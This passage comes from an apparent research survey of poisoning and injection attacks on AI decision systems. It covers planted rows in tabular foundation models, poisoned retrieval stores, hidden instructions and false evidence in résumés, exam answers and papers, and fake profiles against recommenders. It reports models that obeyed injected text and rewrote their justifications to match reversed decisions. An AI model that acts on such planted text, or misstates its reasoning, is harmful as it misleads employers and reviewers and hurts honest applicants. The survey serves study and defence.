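Logistic regression, the method behind the invoice formula, fits a few shared weights to all the records, so one planted copy typically changed its probability by only about 0.003. An invoice that scored 0.75 would still score about 0.75. This fits the loan experiments of Gupta and colleagues, who needed to relabel many records to change one decision. But logistic regression was also the least accurate of the five methods. Its average AUC without an attack was 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN. A company that replaces it with a tabular foundation model would probably get better predictions, but would also give each record much more influence over them.

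CatBoost, a widely used tree-based method, flipped about as often as TabICL, but mostly on different datasets. Alparslan chose the datasets because the two foundation models performed well on them, so the table is not a fair ranking of how vulnerable the five methods are in general. It does show that a planted row can also change a conventional model's predictions, though only after a training run, which the foundation models don't need.

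### How one row changes the vote

TabPFN reaches its decision by a weighted vote of the context rows, and the weights can be read directly from the model:

P(wrong label) = Σ aⱼ over the rows j with the wrong label, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here q and kⱼ are lists of d = 64 numbers that represent the query row and context row j. The more closely kⱼ matches q, the more weight row j gets. The weights sum to 1, and TabPFN averages them over six parallel calculations and eight versions of the model. The prediction flips when rows with the wrong label have more than half the total weight.

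An exact copy of the target should match it better than any other row, so one might expect the copy to win the vote on its own. With a single copy, that happened for only 11% of the flipped targets. Alparslan reports these average weights, rounded here:

| Targets | Rows with the true label | Genuine rows with the wrong label | Planted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped by one copy, before the attack | 89% | 11% | none |
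| Flipped by one copy, after | 23% | 45% | 31% |
| Not flipped by one copy, before the attack | 97% | 3% | none |
| Not flipped by one copy, after | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Flipped by three copies, after | 4% | 24% | 72% |

In the experiment, the planted row took 31%, and the genuine rows with the wrong label also rose from 11% to 45%, mostly at the expense of rows with the true label. The wrong label ended up with about 77%, so the model predicted it with some confidence. If the other rows had instead shared the remaining 69% in the same proportions as before, the wrong label would have had about 39% (31% + 0.11 × 69%), and the average prediction would not have changed.

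The genuine rows can gain weight because the final vote follows 24 network layers, in which the representation of every row changes in response to the context rows and their labels. A planted label can therefore affect how well other rows match the query. The measurements do not show whether q moves towards the genuine rows with the wrong label or their k moves towards q. With three copies, the planted rows have 72% of the weight, which is usually enough to change the prediction without extra weight on the genuine rows.

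TabICL's last step turns a list of numbers representing the query row directly into a prediction, so there is no vote to inspect. Alparslan instead compared the direction of this list with the average direction of each class. One planted copy turned the flipped targets away from their original direction (the cosine between old and new fell to 0.78, where 1 means no change), while the class averages barely changed, with cosines of 0.998 or above. The number of wrong labels among a target's 25 nearest genuine rows rose from about 1 before the attack to about 21 after it. Direction only approximates what the model does, and about a quarter of the flipped targets were still slightly closer to the true class.

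### Is the inference sound?

Alparslan argues that the models infer correctly from forged evidence. Three observations are the main support for this argument. The prediction follows the copy's label, whether that label is true or false. More copies have more effect. Genuine evidence also counteracts the planted rows, since a prediction is harder to flip when the target lies deep inside its own class or the context contains a correctly labelled duplicate.

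These observations do not show that a model weighs single rows correctly, because a model that gives them far too much importance would produce the same three results. The random forest did produce them. Its predictions followed the label, additional copies flipped a few more of them, and all 16 targets that did not flip after one copy had a genuine duplicate. But a tree that keeps splitting until it isolates a single row has memorised that row, so its prediction there rests on very little evidence.

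One can instead ask how much a single copy ought to change a prediction. Suppose the copy records the same case as the target, and that recorded labels are wrong with probability e. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the wrong label after = odds before × (1 − e) / e

If a target starts with an 11% probability of the wrong label, the odds of that label before the new record are 0.11/0.89, or 0.12. If 5% of labels are wrong, the record multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises them to about 2.3, a probability of 70%. For a target that starts at 3%, the same calculation gives 37%. TabPFN's averages were 77% and 31%, roughly consistent with trusting the records and assuming that 5% of labels are wrong. If 20% were wrong, the first target's probability should rise only to 33%, and its predicted label should not flip.

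The models have no fixed value of e, and they differ from each other. On a dataset called "climate-model", one copy flipped 25% of TabICL's correct predictions and 95% of TabPFN's. These can hardly both be the right response to the same evidence. The correct response also depends on why a dataset is difficult. An identical case is strong evidence about the target if the label follows a complicated rule, but weak evidence if the label is partly random. One copy flipped 3% of TabICL's correct predictions on "credit" and 72% on a dataset called "jannis", though the two datasets were about equally difficult. Both responses may be correct, but we can't tell from the experiment.

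"Sound inference" is a fair description if we assume that every row is honest and independent of the others. A clerk might doubt that on seeing three identical records with amounts that match to the cent. They look like one record entered three times, and most clerks would not count them as three separate confirmations. A future model could discount such copies, but Alparslan's practical conclusion still holds. No model can determine from a single plausible row whether its label is true, so the defence has to begin with the table the row came from.

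### Who could plant the row?

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, but does need extensive access to the data. Alparslan assumes that the attacker can write and overwrite entries in the source table, knows every value of the target row in advance, and can get the copies into the context before the prediction. The person best placed to do this is someone who records cases and their outcomes and also submits a case of their own. For example, a loan officer who applies for a loan at their own bank might be able to add a fictitious past customer with the same details as theirs and the label "repaid".

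An outside invoice fraudster cannot write labels directly, but might get a "not fraud" label by first sending an invoice that nobody disputes. That invoice would have to match the later one in every column, including the changed bank account, and the software would probably have held it because of that change. Columns the company calculates itself, such as the number of invoices a supplier has sent so far, would also differ between the two invoices.

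The effect of planted rows also depends on how the software selects the context. In the experiment, the whole table formed the context. If a company has 200,000 closed cases and draws 2,000 of them at random, each planted row has a 1% chance of selection. To get three copies into the context on average, the attacker would need 300 in the table, which somebody might notice. BigQuery also takes a sample when the labelled table is large, according to Sethi and Cheng. Other systems search for the rows most similar to the query. An exact copy is then certain to be selected, but it appears alongside the genuine rows most like the target, which may offset its effect. According to SAP's product page for SAP-RPT, a feature due in late 2026 will choose the context automatically, which could make planting harder or easier depending on how it chooses.

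Genuine duplicates protected well against planted copies. Seventeen of the 1,480 targets already had at least one exact, correctly labelled duplicate in the context, and one planted copy flipped none of them. Five copies flipped only targets with at most three duplicates. Duplicates are rare in tables with many precise measurements but common in simple tables. The invoice formula uses two yes-or-no columns and the supplier's age, so ages from 0 to 19 allow only 80 possible rows. A company with thousands of past invoices would have dozens of genuine cases for most of those rows.

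Alparslan proposes checking for exact duplicates of the query row before every prediction. In the experiment, this check found every planted row. On clean data it raised an alarm for about 2% of rows on average, but the rate was 29% on one dataset, 19% on another and zero on most. Almost every invoice in the three-column invoice table would set it off. The check is most useful where duplicates are rare, but even there an attacker could evade it by changing the amount in the planted row by one cent. The study did not test how often such near-copies flip a prediction, but with a difference that small, the effect could well be similar to that of an exact copy.

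The other two proposals apply whatever form the attack takes. Anyone who can write to the source of the context can influence the model, so only people who need to record cases should have write permission. Permission to change the software that assembles the context should be limited in the same way. The company should also log the context used for each prediction and where it came from, because an attacker can delete the planted row afterwards. According to SAP's tutorial, its service never stores the data sent to SAP-RPT, so customers who want such a log have to keep it themselves. A log may especially deter employees, who would know that a row they planted stays visible there after they delete it.

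These results cover only numerical columns, two possible labels and fairly small contexts. SAP sells a product based on TabPFN-3.5, but the study did not test SAP-RPT, TabFM or Kumo's model, and these may respond differently to a planted row.

### Planted passages in a document store

A language model can use documents instead of rows as evidence. In a typical retrieval system, software converts each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way, finds the k passages with the most similar vectors and adds them to the model's context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

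A planted passage has to get through two stages. The search must rank it among the top k, and the model must then change its answer after reading it:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

The system retrieves a passage from the database only if it shares a subject with the question, however persuasive the passage is. The passage must also contain something new to affect the model's output, so one that only repeats known facts about the right supplier will reach the model but have no effect.

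Suppose an invoice feature uses a language model that reads the company's stored correspondence before rating an invoice's risk. A fraudster posing as a supplier sends a message announcing a new bank account, and the mail system files it. A week later, the forged invoice arrives. The feature searches for passages about the supplier and its bank details and finds the message. The model then rates the invoice as low risk because the supplier appears to have announced the change. The message contains false evidence that could have fooled a clerk too, but no instruction to the model.

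*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this type of attack as a research problem. The attacker chooses a question and the answer they want, then writes a few texts to produce that answer. The paper treats writing these texts as an optimisation problem, with one version for attackers who know the system's internals and another for those who do not. With five planted texts per question in a database of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. The defences the researchers tried were insufficient.

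A retrieval system uses only the top few passages, so a planted text competes only with others on the same subject. Adding another million documents about other suppliers would not make the forged message less likely to be retrieved. If the system fetches five passages, five planted texts could fill the whole selection and leave the model with no genuine evidence. Those five texts would be 0.0005% of a database of one million, but that figure is not really comparable to the 1% of messages that disabled SpamBayes, because SpamBayes adds up word counts over its whole training set.

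*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed that advantage by allowing only one planted text per question. The two versions of its attack, CorruptRAG, still manipulated answers on several datasets and did better than existing attacks. Planting one text is closer to what an outsider could do unnoticed. It is also a harder test of the second stage, because genuine passages may remain beside the planted one. Other methods concentrate on the first stage. *RevPRAG* (2024) briefly describes an earlier one that changes individual pieces of a text until it resembles a whole set of expected questions, so the text could turn up in answers to many different users.

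The 90% from *PoisonedRAG* measures how often a system gave a chosen answer to a chosen question, not the probability of changing a supplier's risk rating. A rating usually draws on other evidence, such as the invoice and the account number on file, and the planted passage may not outweigh it. But a small change in the score may be enough to change the rating if the score is already close to the threshold. The question is also easier to predict than one a person types into a chatbot, because business software often sends the same template for every case and changes only the names and amounts.

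The most important difference from the attack on tables is access. Someone usually has to work for the company or break into its systems to plant a labelled row, but document stores are often designed to hold text from outsiders, including e-mails, support tickets and files that suppliers upload. *RevPRAG* points out that if the search also covers the web, an attacker can put the text on a website and wait for the system to retrieve it.

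Planted text is also harder to detect than a planted row. An exact copy of the query row is unusual in many tables that haven't been tampered with, so software can look for one. In a document store, a close match is not suspicious, because the search is supposed to find passages that closely match the question. *RevPRAG* therefore examines the language model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while answering) for signs that an answer rests on planted text. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model through an online service usually does not have.

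## How can a submitted document raise its own score?

A planted passage has no effect unless a search retrieves it, but a submitted document doesn't need to be retrieved because the software's task is to read it. When a language model screens job applicants, marks exam answers or reviews research papers, the person being assessed supplies much of the text and wants a high score.

### Criteria and evidence in one text

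Screening software often works from a template. It inserts the job requirements in one place and the résumé in another, and sends the whole text to the model:

s = M(I + J + R)

I stands for the employer's instructions, J for the job requirements and R for the résumé. The plus signs mean the software joins them end to end. Nothing on an invoice can change the weights in the invoice formula. A language model's parameters are also fixed, but they do not contain the criteria for this job. The model takes those criteria from the text it is reading, so a sentence in R can change how it applies J.

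*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) points out that developers have no standard way to mark off the untrusted part of such a template. It also cites an earlier finding that a model that grades answers can give a passing grade to an input as trivial as a colon or the word "Solution".

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) distinguish between interpreting evidence and changing a rule. Applicants may supply evidence that they meet a requirement, but only the employer may waive the requirement. A human recruiter knows who wrote the job advertisement and who wrote the résumé, but a model that receives both as one text has to infer from wording and position which sentences have authority.

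An applicant who wants to exploit this usually needs to hide it from the recruiter. According to Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, the added text must therefore be invisible on the page but survive extraction, when software pulls the words from the file. White letters on a white background can do both, because extraction may keep the characters and drop the colour. Barach lists other hiding places, including zero-size text, comments in the file's markup and document metadata. His tests used a simulated screener, which he programmed to obey instructions that reach the wrong part of the prompt, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often real models obey.

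A subtler method alters the font. A file stores each letter as a number, and a table in the font determines which shape appears on the page for that number. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed this table in research papers so that people saw harmless text, such as a copyright notice, where text-extraction software read an instruction. Software that reads the words from an image of the page would probably pick up the copyright notice instead. A company's exposure therefore depends on how its software reads files as well as on the model.

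### Orders, false evidence and praise

Instruction injection adds text that directs the model to a particular decision. Data injection adds false or hidden evidence, such as a concealed list of skills, but no instructions. Open self-praise, such as a visible sentence calling the applicant outstanding, adds neither instructions nor new facts. These differences matter because a model that ignored every instruction in a résumé could still count an invented job as real experience and might give some weight to the praise.

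Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, compared praise with orders. They gave a model an advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic résumés, and asked it to rank the applicants from 1 (best) to 10. They compared this ranking with one in which a single résumé contained an extra sentence. The "descriptive" sentence called the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The "instructive" one told the model to place the candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained. They ran 100 rounds of each test on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with the résumés in random order, and calculated two measures:

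rank gain = rank without the sentence − rank with the sentence

success rate = rounds with a rank gain above 0 / all rounds

A résumé that moves from seventh to third place has a rank gain of 4. In the equal pools, all ten applicants had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the mixed pools, five applicants had five years and five had ten. The table gives the average rank gain, with the success rate in brackets:

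| Résumé with the extra sentence | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | Descriptive | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| Equal pool | Instructive | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | Descriptive | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | Instructive | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience | Descriptive | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
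| Mixed pool, five years' experience | Instructive | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |

The average starting rank in a pool of ten is 5.5, so the average gain in an equal pool cannot exceed 4.5. On DeepSeek, one sentence of praise came close to that limit, and the order did no better. On GPT-4o-mini, praise mostly failed but the order often worked. GPT-4o-mini's figures for praise in the equal pool look odd, because if only 7% of trials succeeded and the average gain was 0.6, each success must have gained at least 8.6 places on average, out of a maximum of nine. The effect was probably small, but the 0.6 figure may be wrong.

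Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average in mixed pools, although weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones. Their figures for orders on DeepSeek suggest that this happens more than occasionally. The average rank of five résumés in a pool of ten cannot be worse than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places means that a weaker résumé with the order ranked about 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience.

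### Why the gains vanish when everyone does it

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once, and the gains shrank towards zero as the number grew. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that every résumé with the sentence moves above every résumé without it. If k of the ten have the sentence, they share the top k places. Their average rank is then (k + 1)/2 and their average gain is

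5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

In this simple model, an applicant who uses the sentence gains an average of 4.5 places if no one else uses it, 2.5 if five of the ten applicants use it, and none if all ten do. When eight use it, each still has about a two-thirds chance of moving up. In the experiment, however, the success rate on DeepSeek was approaching zero when eight applicants had the sentence, so the sentence had probably also lost some of its effect.

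Applicants may still feel pressure to add the sentence. In the same model, when k applicants add it, each of the others falls by an average of k/2 places. If nine out of ten add it, the remaining applicant drops from an average rank of 5.5 to last.

The gains could persist in software that scores each résumé separately. If the sentence lifts any résumé above a fixed threshold, all ten applicants can pass, and the recruiter gets a longer, less useful shortlist. Widespread injection is also unusual at present. Barach cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. At that rate, if applicants act independently, about 90% of pools of ten would contain no injections and nearly all the rest would contain one, the case with the largest gains.

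A higher score matters in practice only if it moves someone above a cut-off. Suppose the employer interviews the top three of ten applicants. Moving from ninth to fifth, or from second to first, doesn't change who gets an interview. An applicant who moves from fifth to third gets one, and somebody else loses one. Weaker candidates just below the cut-off therefore have the most to gain, and they do the most damage when they succeed, because they displace people the employer would have preferred. The real differences between candidates near the cut-off may also be small, which makes their order easier to reverse.

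Baxi and colleagues did not model shortlists, and their results come from one job, small candidate pools, and résumés built on a single template. Their "low-quality" candidates all met the minimum requirement, so the experiment does not show that a sentence in a résumé can get an unqualified person hired. Newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

### Invented jobs and relaxed requirements

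*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material, 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The model classed each profile as "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match". An attack counted as successful if it moved the profile up at least one class.

The researchers tried four kinds of hidden text: an order, a list of relevant keywords, an invented job with the right skills, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. They tested each kind in four places in the profile. These are the average success rates for some of the models:

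| Model | Order | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |

The invented job worked better than the order in ten of the study's twelve model settings. That makes sense if developers have trained their models to distrust orders in documents, since an invented job looks like the evidence a screener is supposed to use. A keyword list is also evidence of a kind, but it was usually the weakest attack, perhaps because it does not say where the applicant used the skills.

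The false notice was the most effective attack in nine of the twelve settings. It changes the criteria, which in Roy and colleagues' terms only the employer has the right to do. The four types of attack are hard to compare cleanly, however, because the notice also included orders to treat everyone as a strong match, and the invented job came with a claim that the applicant was perfect for the position. The hidden text also reached the models with its formatting codes and some labels that identified it as hidden. Real extraction software might remove those clues or the text itself.

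The results for GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning are hard to interpret. Every kind of hidden text, even the keyword list, succeeded more than 90% of the time, and where it was placed made almost no difference. With high reasoning, the same model was among the more resistant. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training may be responsible, because it is based on whether an output is harmful, and a favourable verdict on a résumé is harmless in itself. But that would not explain why the two reasoning settings differ. Perhaps almost any added text raised the model's verdicts. Adding harmless text of the same length would test this, much as Alparslan's correctly labelled copies did for tables. Some of the lowest rates in the table may also be due to chance, since a model can classify the same profile differently on a second reading.

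Hidden text helped clearly unsuitable applicants get through. Three people with experience in hiring for software and machine-learning jobs judged 61 of the pairs, and all three agreed that 19 were not a match. Without an attack, the models accepted 5% of these 19. With hidden text, they accepted 42%, averaged over models and attacks. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, but this is more direct evidence of harm than a change of rank among qualified applicants.

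The choice of model can matter more than any attack. On the same 463 pairs, with no hidden text, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80% of the candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%. The human judges also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Many applicants are therefore close to some model's or judge's cut-off, and a small boost may be enough to get them accepted.

### Exam answers and research papers

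Unlike a job applicant, who can read the advertisement, a student doesn't know the exam questions in advance. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, therefore tested texts that a student could prepare before the exam. They added these texts to real student answers to 30 questions in four subjects and asked five models to mark the results. On average, the added text raised the mark in 56.9% of cases.

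Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant to orders, which raised its marks less than 10% of the time. It was much more vulnerable to 32 invented examples of a grader giving full marks to student answers regardless of quality. Even after the researchers added a warning to the marking prompt, the examples raised about 40% of its marks, while orders lowered its marks slightly on average. The examples contain no orders, but the model takes them as evidence of how a grader marks answers, so they work like the planted rows in a tabular foundation model's context.

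Researchers have also hidden orders in papers that they expected a language model to review. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested this on 12 models, using 898 papers submitted to two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They added a hidden order to write a positive review to papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. In each of the three conference editions they sampled, three Gemini models then gave higher scores to 73% to 79% of these papers, while GPT-5.4 did so for 7% to 13% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 9% to 13%. More than 60% of the papers reached 8 or above on the Gemini models, compared with at most 5% on GPT-5.4.

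In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction mattered most. Putting the instruction at the end of the paper worked better than putting it at the beginning, but repeating it did not reliably help.

Some of the hidden instructions that authors have put in their papers would not have worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of one found in real papers, which asked for a positive review with no negatives. The researchers added it to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o to review them five times each. The model still listed weaknesses, and its reviews were already very positive without the instruction. Finding a hidden instruction therefore doesn't prove that it changed the review, but the organisers of ICLR 2026 classify hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct either way.

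### Results on newer models

In November 2026, Roy and colleagues published tests of four models on résumés with embedded instructions. When the prompt contained no protection, three of the four often followed those instructions. One of the three was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a successor to the DeepSeek model that Baxi and colleagues found easy to influence. Simple measures to separate evidence from instructions reduced the problem on some models but not all.

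The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that Mu and colleagues had also tested. In their experiment, orders succeeded against it 12% to 16% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it used, but the false notice about relaxed requirements succeeded 66% to 74% of the time. A model that passes a test that uses orders may therefore still fail when a document contains a false statement about the job.

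A recruiter who checks the model's explanation may not notice the manipulation either. Roy and colleagues examined 93 cases in which an embedded order or an unauthorized user request had reversed a decision. In all 93, the model's justification had a new problem. In one example, the model changed its finding on a requirement from "not met" to "met" and wrote an explanation to match. The recruiter would have to go back to the résumé to notice this.

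None of these studies tested the latest flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted plain orders, which suggests that the crudest attacks will fail more often on their successors. There is less reason to expect that for invented evidence, because even a more capable model cannot verify from a résumé alone that the applicant held a job.

### Where does self-presentation end?

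Employers expect applicants to present themselves well, and some ways of doing so exploit the selection process without breaking any rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call this gaming. Their example is a school that predicts a child's success from the number of books in the home, because the two are correlated. Parents who find out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

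They describe the situation as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). A contestant with true features x can present different features y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

The Jury wants its decision on y to be correct for the original x. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a contestant who would otherwise be rejected will make any change that costs less than 2 and leads to acceptance.

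Suppose that applicants with a true score above 60 out of 100 are qualified, and that each extra point costs 0.1 in coaching and editing. If the cut-off is 60 and applicants can afford fewer than 20 extra points, everyone with a true score above 40 can get in. A Jury that expects this can raise the cut-off to 80 so that only qualified applicants get in, but those with true scores between 60 and 80 then have to pay for help they would not otherwise need. This also assumes that everyone pays the same amount per point. Applicants who pay 0.2 can afford fewer than ten extra points, so the higher cut-off shuts out those with true scores between 60 and 70, even though they are qualified.

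A hidden instruction defeats this solution. It takes almost no effort to write, and if it works, it can lift an applicant with any true score above any cut-off. The Jury then has to stop the text from affecting the score or penalize its use, as ICLR's misconduct rule does. If the chance of detection is p and the penalty is L, the instruction is no longer worth trying once p × L reaches 2, so even a severe penalty does little to deter it when detection is rare.

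The best classifier can be hard to find even when changes are costly. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for some kinds of cost, including the books example, but prove that the general problem is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding classifiers that are only locally best, meaning no small change would improve them.

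Honest editing can also change decisions. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote synthetic résumés for 17 occupations without changing the qualifications. They made some wordier, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose or imitated text extraction errors. With small open models, these changes altered the results of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates. These figures include changes to and from a tie, and some pairs were equally qualified, so many of the altered decisions may have been close. Still, with some models, an applicant may gain more from good editing than from hiding a list of keywords.

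The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what is legitimate. A better test is whether the applicant would mind if the recruiter saw what the model read. Polished prose passes. A list of skills in white text fails, even if the applicant has them all, because the recruiter cannot question a hidden claim. A visible lie passes, but employers already have reasons unrelated to AI to reject it. A visible instruction to the model also passes, although the applicant has no authority to give it.

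Open self-praise is legitimate by any of these standards. Cover letters are full of it, and experienced recruiters give it little weight because anyone can write it. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked an applicant four places higher because of one such sentence, and the employer is at fault for choosing that model to rank applicants.

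## How does planted content change what a system recommends?

A résumé mainly changes the score of the person who wrote it, whereas recommendations depend on what many other people have rated, bought or written. A seller who wants to promote a product can therefore pose as those people.

The simplest recommender ranks products by their average rating. Suppose a product has 40 ratings that average 3.2 out of 5, and the seller adds ten fives from fake accounts. The new average is

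(40 × 3.2 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 3.56

The product now ranks above a rival that averages 3.5. If the product had 4,000 ratings, the same ten ratings of 5 would raise its average by less than 0.01.

### Why fake customers imitate real ones

Many shops rank products differently for each customer. One common method, collaborative filtering, predicts how much a customer will like a product from the ratings of people with similar tastes:

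p(u, i) = r̄ᵤ + Σ w(u, v) × (r(v, i) − r̄ᵥ) / Σ |w(u, v)|

Here r(v, i) is customer v's rating of product i, r̄ᵤ and r̄ᵥ are the average ratings that u and v give, and w(u, v) measures how similar their past ratings are. The sums cover the customers most similar to u who have rated the product, for example the top 20.

Suppose that customer u's average is 3.6 and that the 20 most similar customers, each with a weight of 0.3, rated the product 0.4 below their own averages. The prediction is 3.2. Ten fake accounts that give the product a five and everything else random ratings may have no effect, because they don't resemble u enough to enter the top 20. But suppose they have copied the tastes of typical customers, so that each has a weight of 0.4 and an average of 3.6. They then replace ten of the 20, and the prediction is

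3.6 + (10 × 0.3 × (−0.4) + 10 × 0.4 × 1.4) / (10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.4) ≈ 4.2

The same ten ratings of 5 that raised a simple average by 0.36 raise this prediction by one point. Twenty such accounts would raise it to 5.0.

Much of the later research on fake profiles follows an experiment that Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, ran on film ratings, building on earlier tests by O'Mahony and colleagues. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles to the ratings of 7,463 users. Each fake profile gave the top rating to 22 target films. Some profiles rated all the other films at random around the overall average of 3.6. Others, the imitators, rated each film close to its own average, which many sites publish. These are the results with 100 fake profiles:

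| Recommender compares | Fake profiles | Change in predicted rating | Target films in an average user's top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Random | +0.83 | from 0.6 to about 10 |
| Users | Imitators | +1.30 | from 0.6 to about 11 |
| Films | Random | +0.07 | from 0.2 to under 1 |
| Films | Imitators | +0.47 | from 0.2 to under 1 |

Adding 25 imitator profiles, a third of 1% of the users, raised the predictions by 1.03 points in the system that compared users. Random profiles also had a clear effect there, probably because some happened to resemble real users.

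The system that compared films was harder to influence because it predicts a user's rating from that user's own ratings of similar films. Fake profiles can change which films count as similar, but not the user's own ratings. Lam and Riedl therefore advised operators to prefer this method. They also advised getting early ratings for new products from a trusted source, such as professional critics, because products with few ratings are the easiest to promote and often the most profitable.

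Fake profiles can also push a rival's product down. With 100 imitator profiles, the target films appeared in users' top 40 lists 71% to 75% less often, whichever method the system used.

An operator who watched only overall accuracy would have seen little change, because the average error on the five-point scale rose by at most 0.023 in any test. Honest customers may amplify the attack. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction shown on the screen. However, the fake profiles in Lam and Riedl's tests would have been easy to catch in practice, because each one had rated every film in the catalogue.

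### Experiments on newer recommenders

Earlier experiments often used enough fake accounts to make up 1% of the user base, which would mean 10,000 for a shop with a million customers. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to need far fewer. The fake customers interact with both the target product and a "trigger" product that is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The recommender learns that the two go together, so it becomes more likely to recommend the target to people who like the trigger. The attacker needs some of the platform's real data to choose the trigger, but shops such as Amazon have published large datasets for research.

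*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to recommenders built on language models. These systems give each product a short code and predict the next code in a customer's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. The attacker adds fake histories in which a popular product comes right before the target product. After retraining, the system recommends the target product to customers whose latest item is the popular one. In one example, a metal clamp that had not been in the top 50 became the first recommendation for someone who had just looked at a digital caliper.

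| Study and data | Fake profiles | Audience | Gain in the share who see the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books | 10 | Target group, top 20 | 0.8 to 1.1 points |
| Mao and colleagues, Steam games | 15 | Target group, top 20 | 0.8 to 0.9 points |
| Mao and colleagues, films | 3 | Target group, top 20 | 0.3 to 1.2 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, industrial goods | 0.5% of histories | People whose latest item is the trigger, top 10 | 36.7 points |
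| Zhang and colleagues, office products | 0.5% of histories | People whose latest item is the trigger, top 10 | 21.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, short videos | 0.5% of histories | People whose latest item is the trigger, top 10 | 23.2 points |

The gains in the last three rows look much larger mainly because the audience is narrower. If 2% of shoppers have just looked at the trigger, a 37-point gain puts the target in front of about 0.7% of all shoppers, close to what Mao and colleagues achieved. But the shoppers who have just looked at the trigger may be the ones a seller most wants to reach.

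Some of the smallest effects may be chance. On the film data, the clean system's figures differed by 0.2 to 0.6 points between two sets of runs, so a gain of 0.3 points from three fake profiles is within that variation. The book results are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests a test group of around 1,050 people, so the best result, 1.14%, would be twelve people. Still, ten accounts achieved this for a book that the clean system had recommended to nobody in the group.

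The order of products in a fake history mattered more than the number of times the target appeared. When Zhang and colleagues used 1% fake histories with random products before the target, the target's exposure rose by 0.1 points or less on the two shopping datasets. Putting a popular product directly before the target raised the gain to 33–43 points. Also choosing the earlier products carefully added 9 points for industrial goods but almost nothing for office products. An attacker could therefore get much of the effect without sophisticated methods.

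Language models can also run the fake accounts. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) had one model coordinate a group of accounts and adapt their behaviour to the recommendations they received. On a small film dataset, the attack raised the share of users with an unpopular target film in their top ten recommendations from 0.18% to 4.0%, while the best earlier attack reached 1.4%. On Amazon data, it raised the share from 0.04% to 1.6%. The gains grew steadily as fake accounts increased from 0.5% to 3% of the user base.

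Some attacks need no fake customers because the victim supplies the feedback. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated an AI agent that manages a person's social-media account. The platform scores each post as follows:

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

A genuine post with a profile similarity of 0.80 and an average similarity of 0.5 to the posts the agent recently liked scores 1.20. A planted post with a profile similarity of only 0.68 scores 1.29 if its average similarity to those liked posts is 0.9. Once the agent has liked a few planted posts, the platform can therefore select others that would not have qualified on profile similarity alone. The attacker needs to know the user's profile. The simulation also ignored the age and popularity of posts, which real platforms may consider. Shopping or purchasing software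 that learns from each user's clicks could have a similar feedback loop.

Sellers can often influence recommendations without fake accounts by rewriting a product's description. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes such text attacks on language-model recommenders as requiring few resources, and notes that text written for one model often works on others.

### Recommendations from web pages

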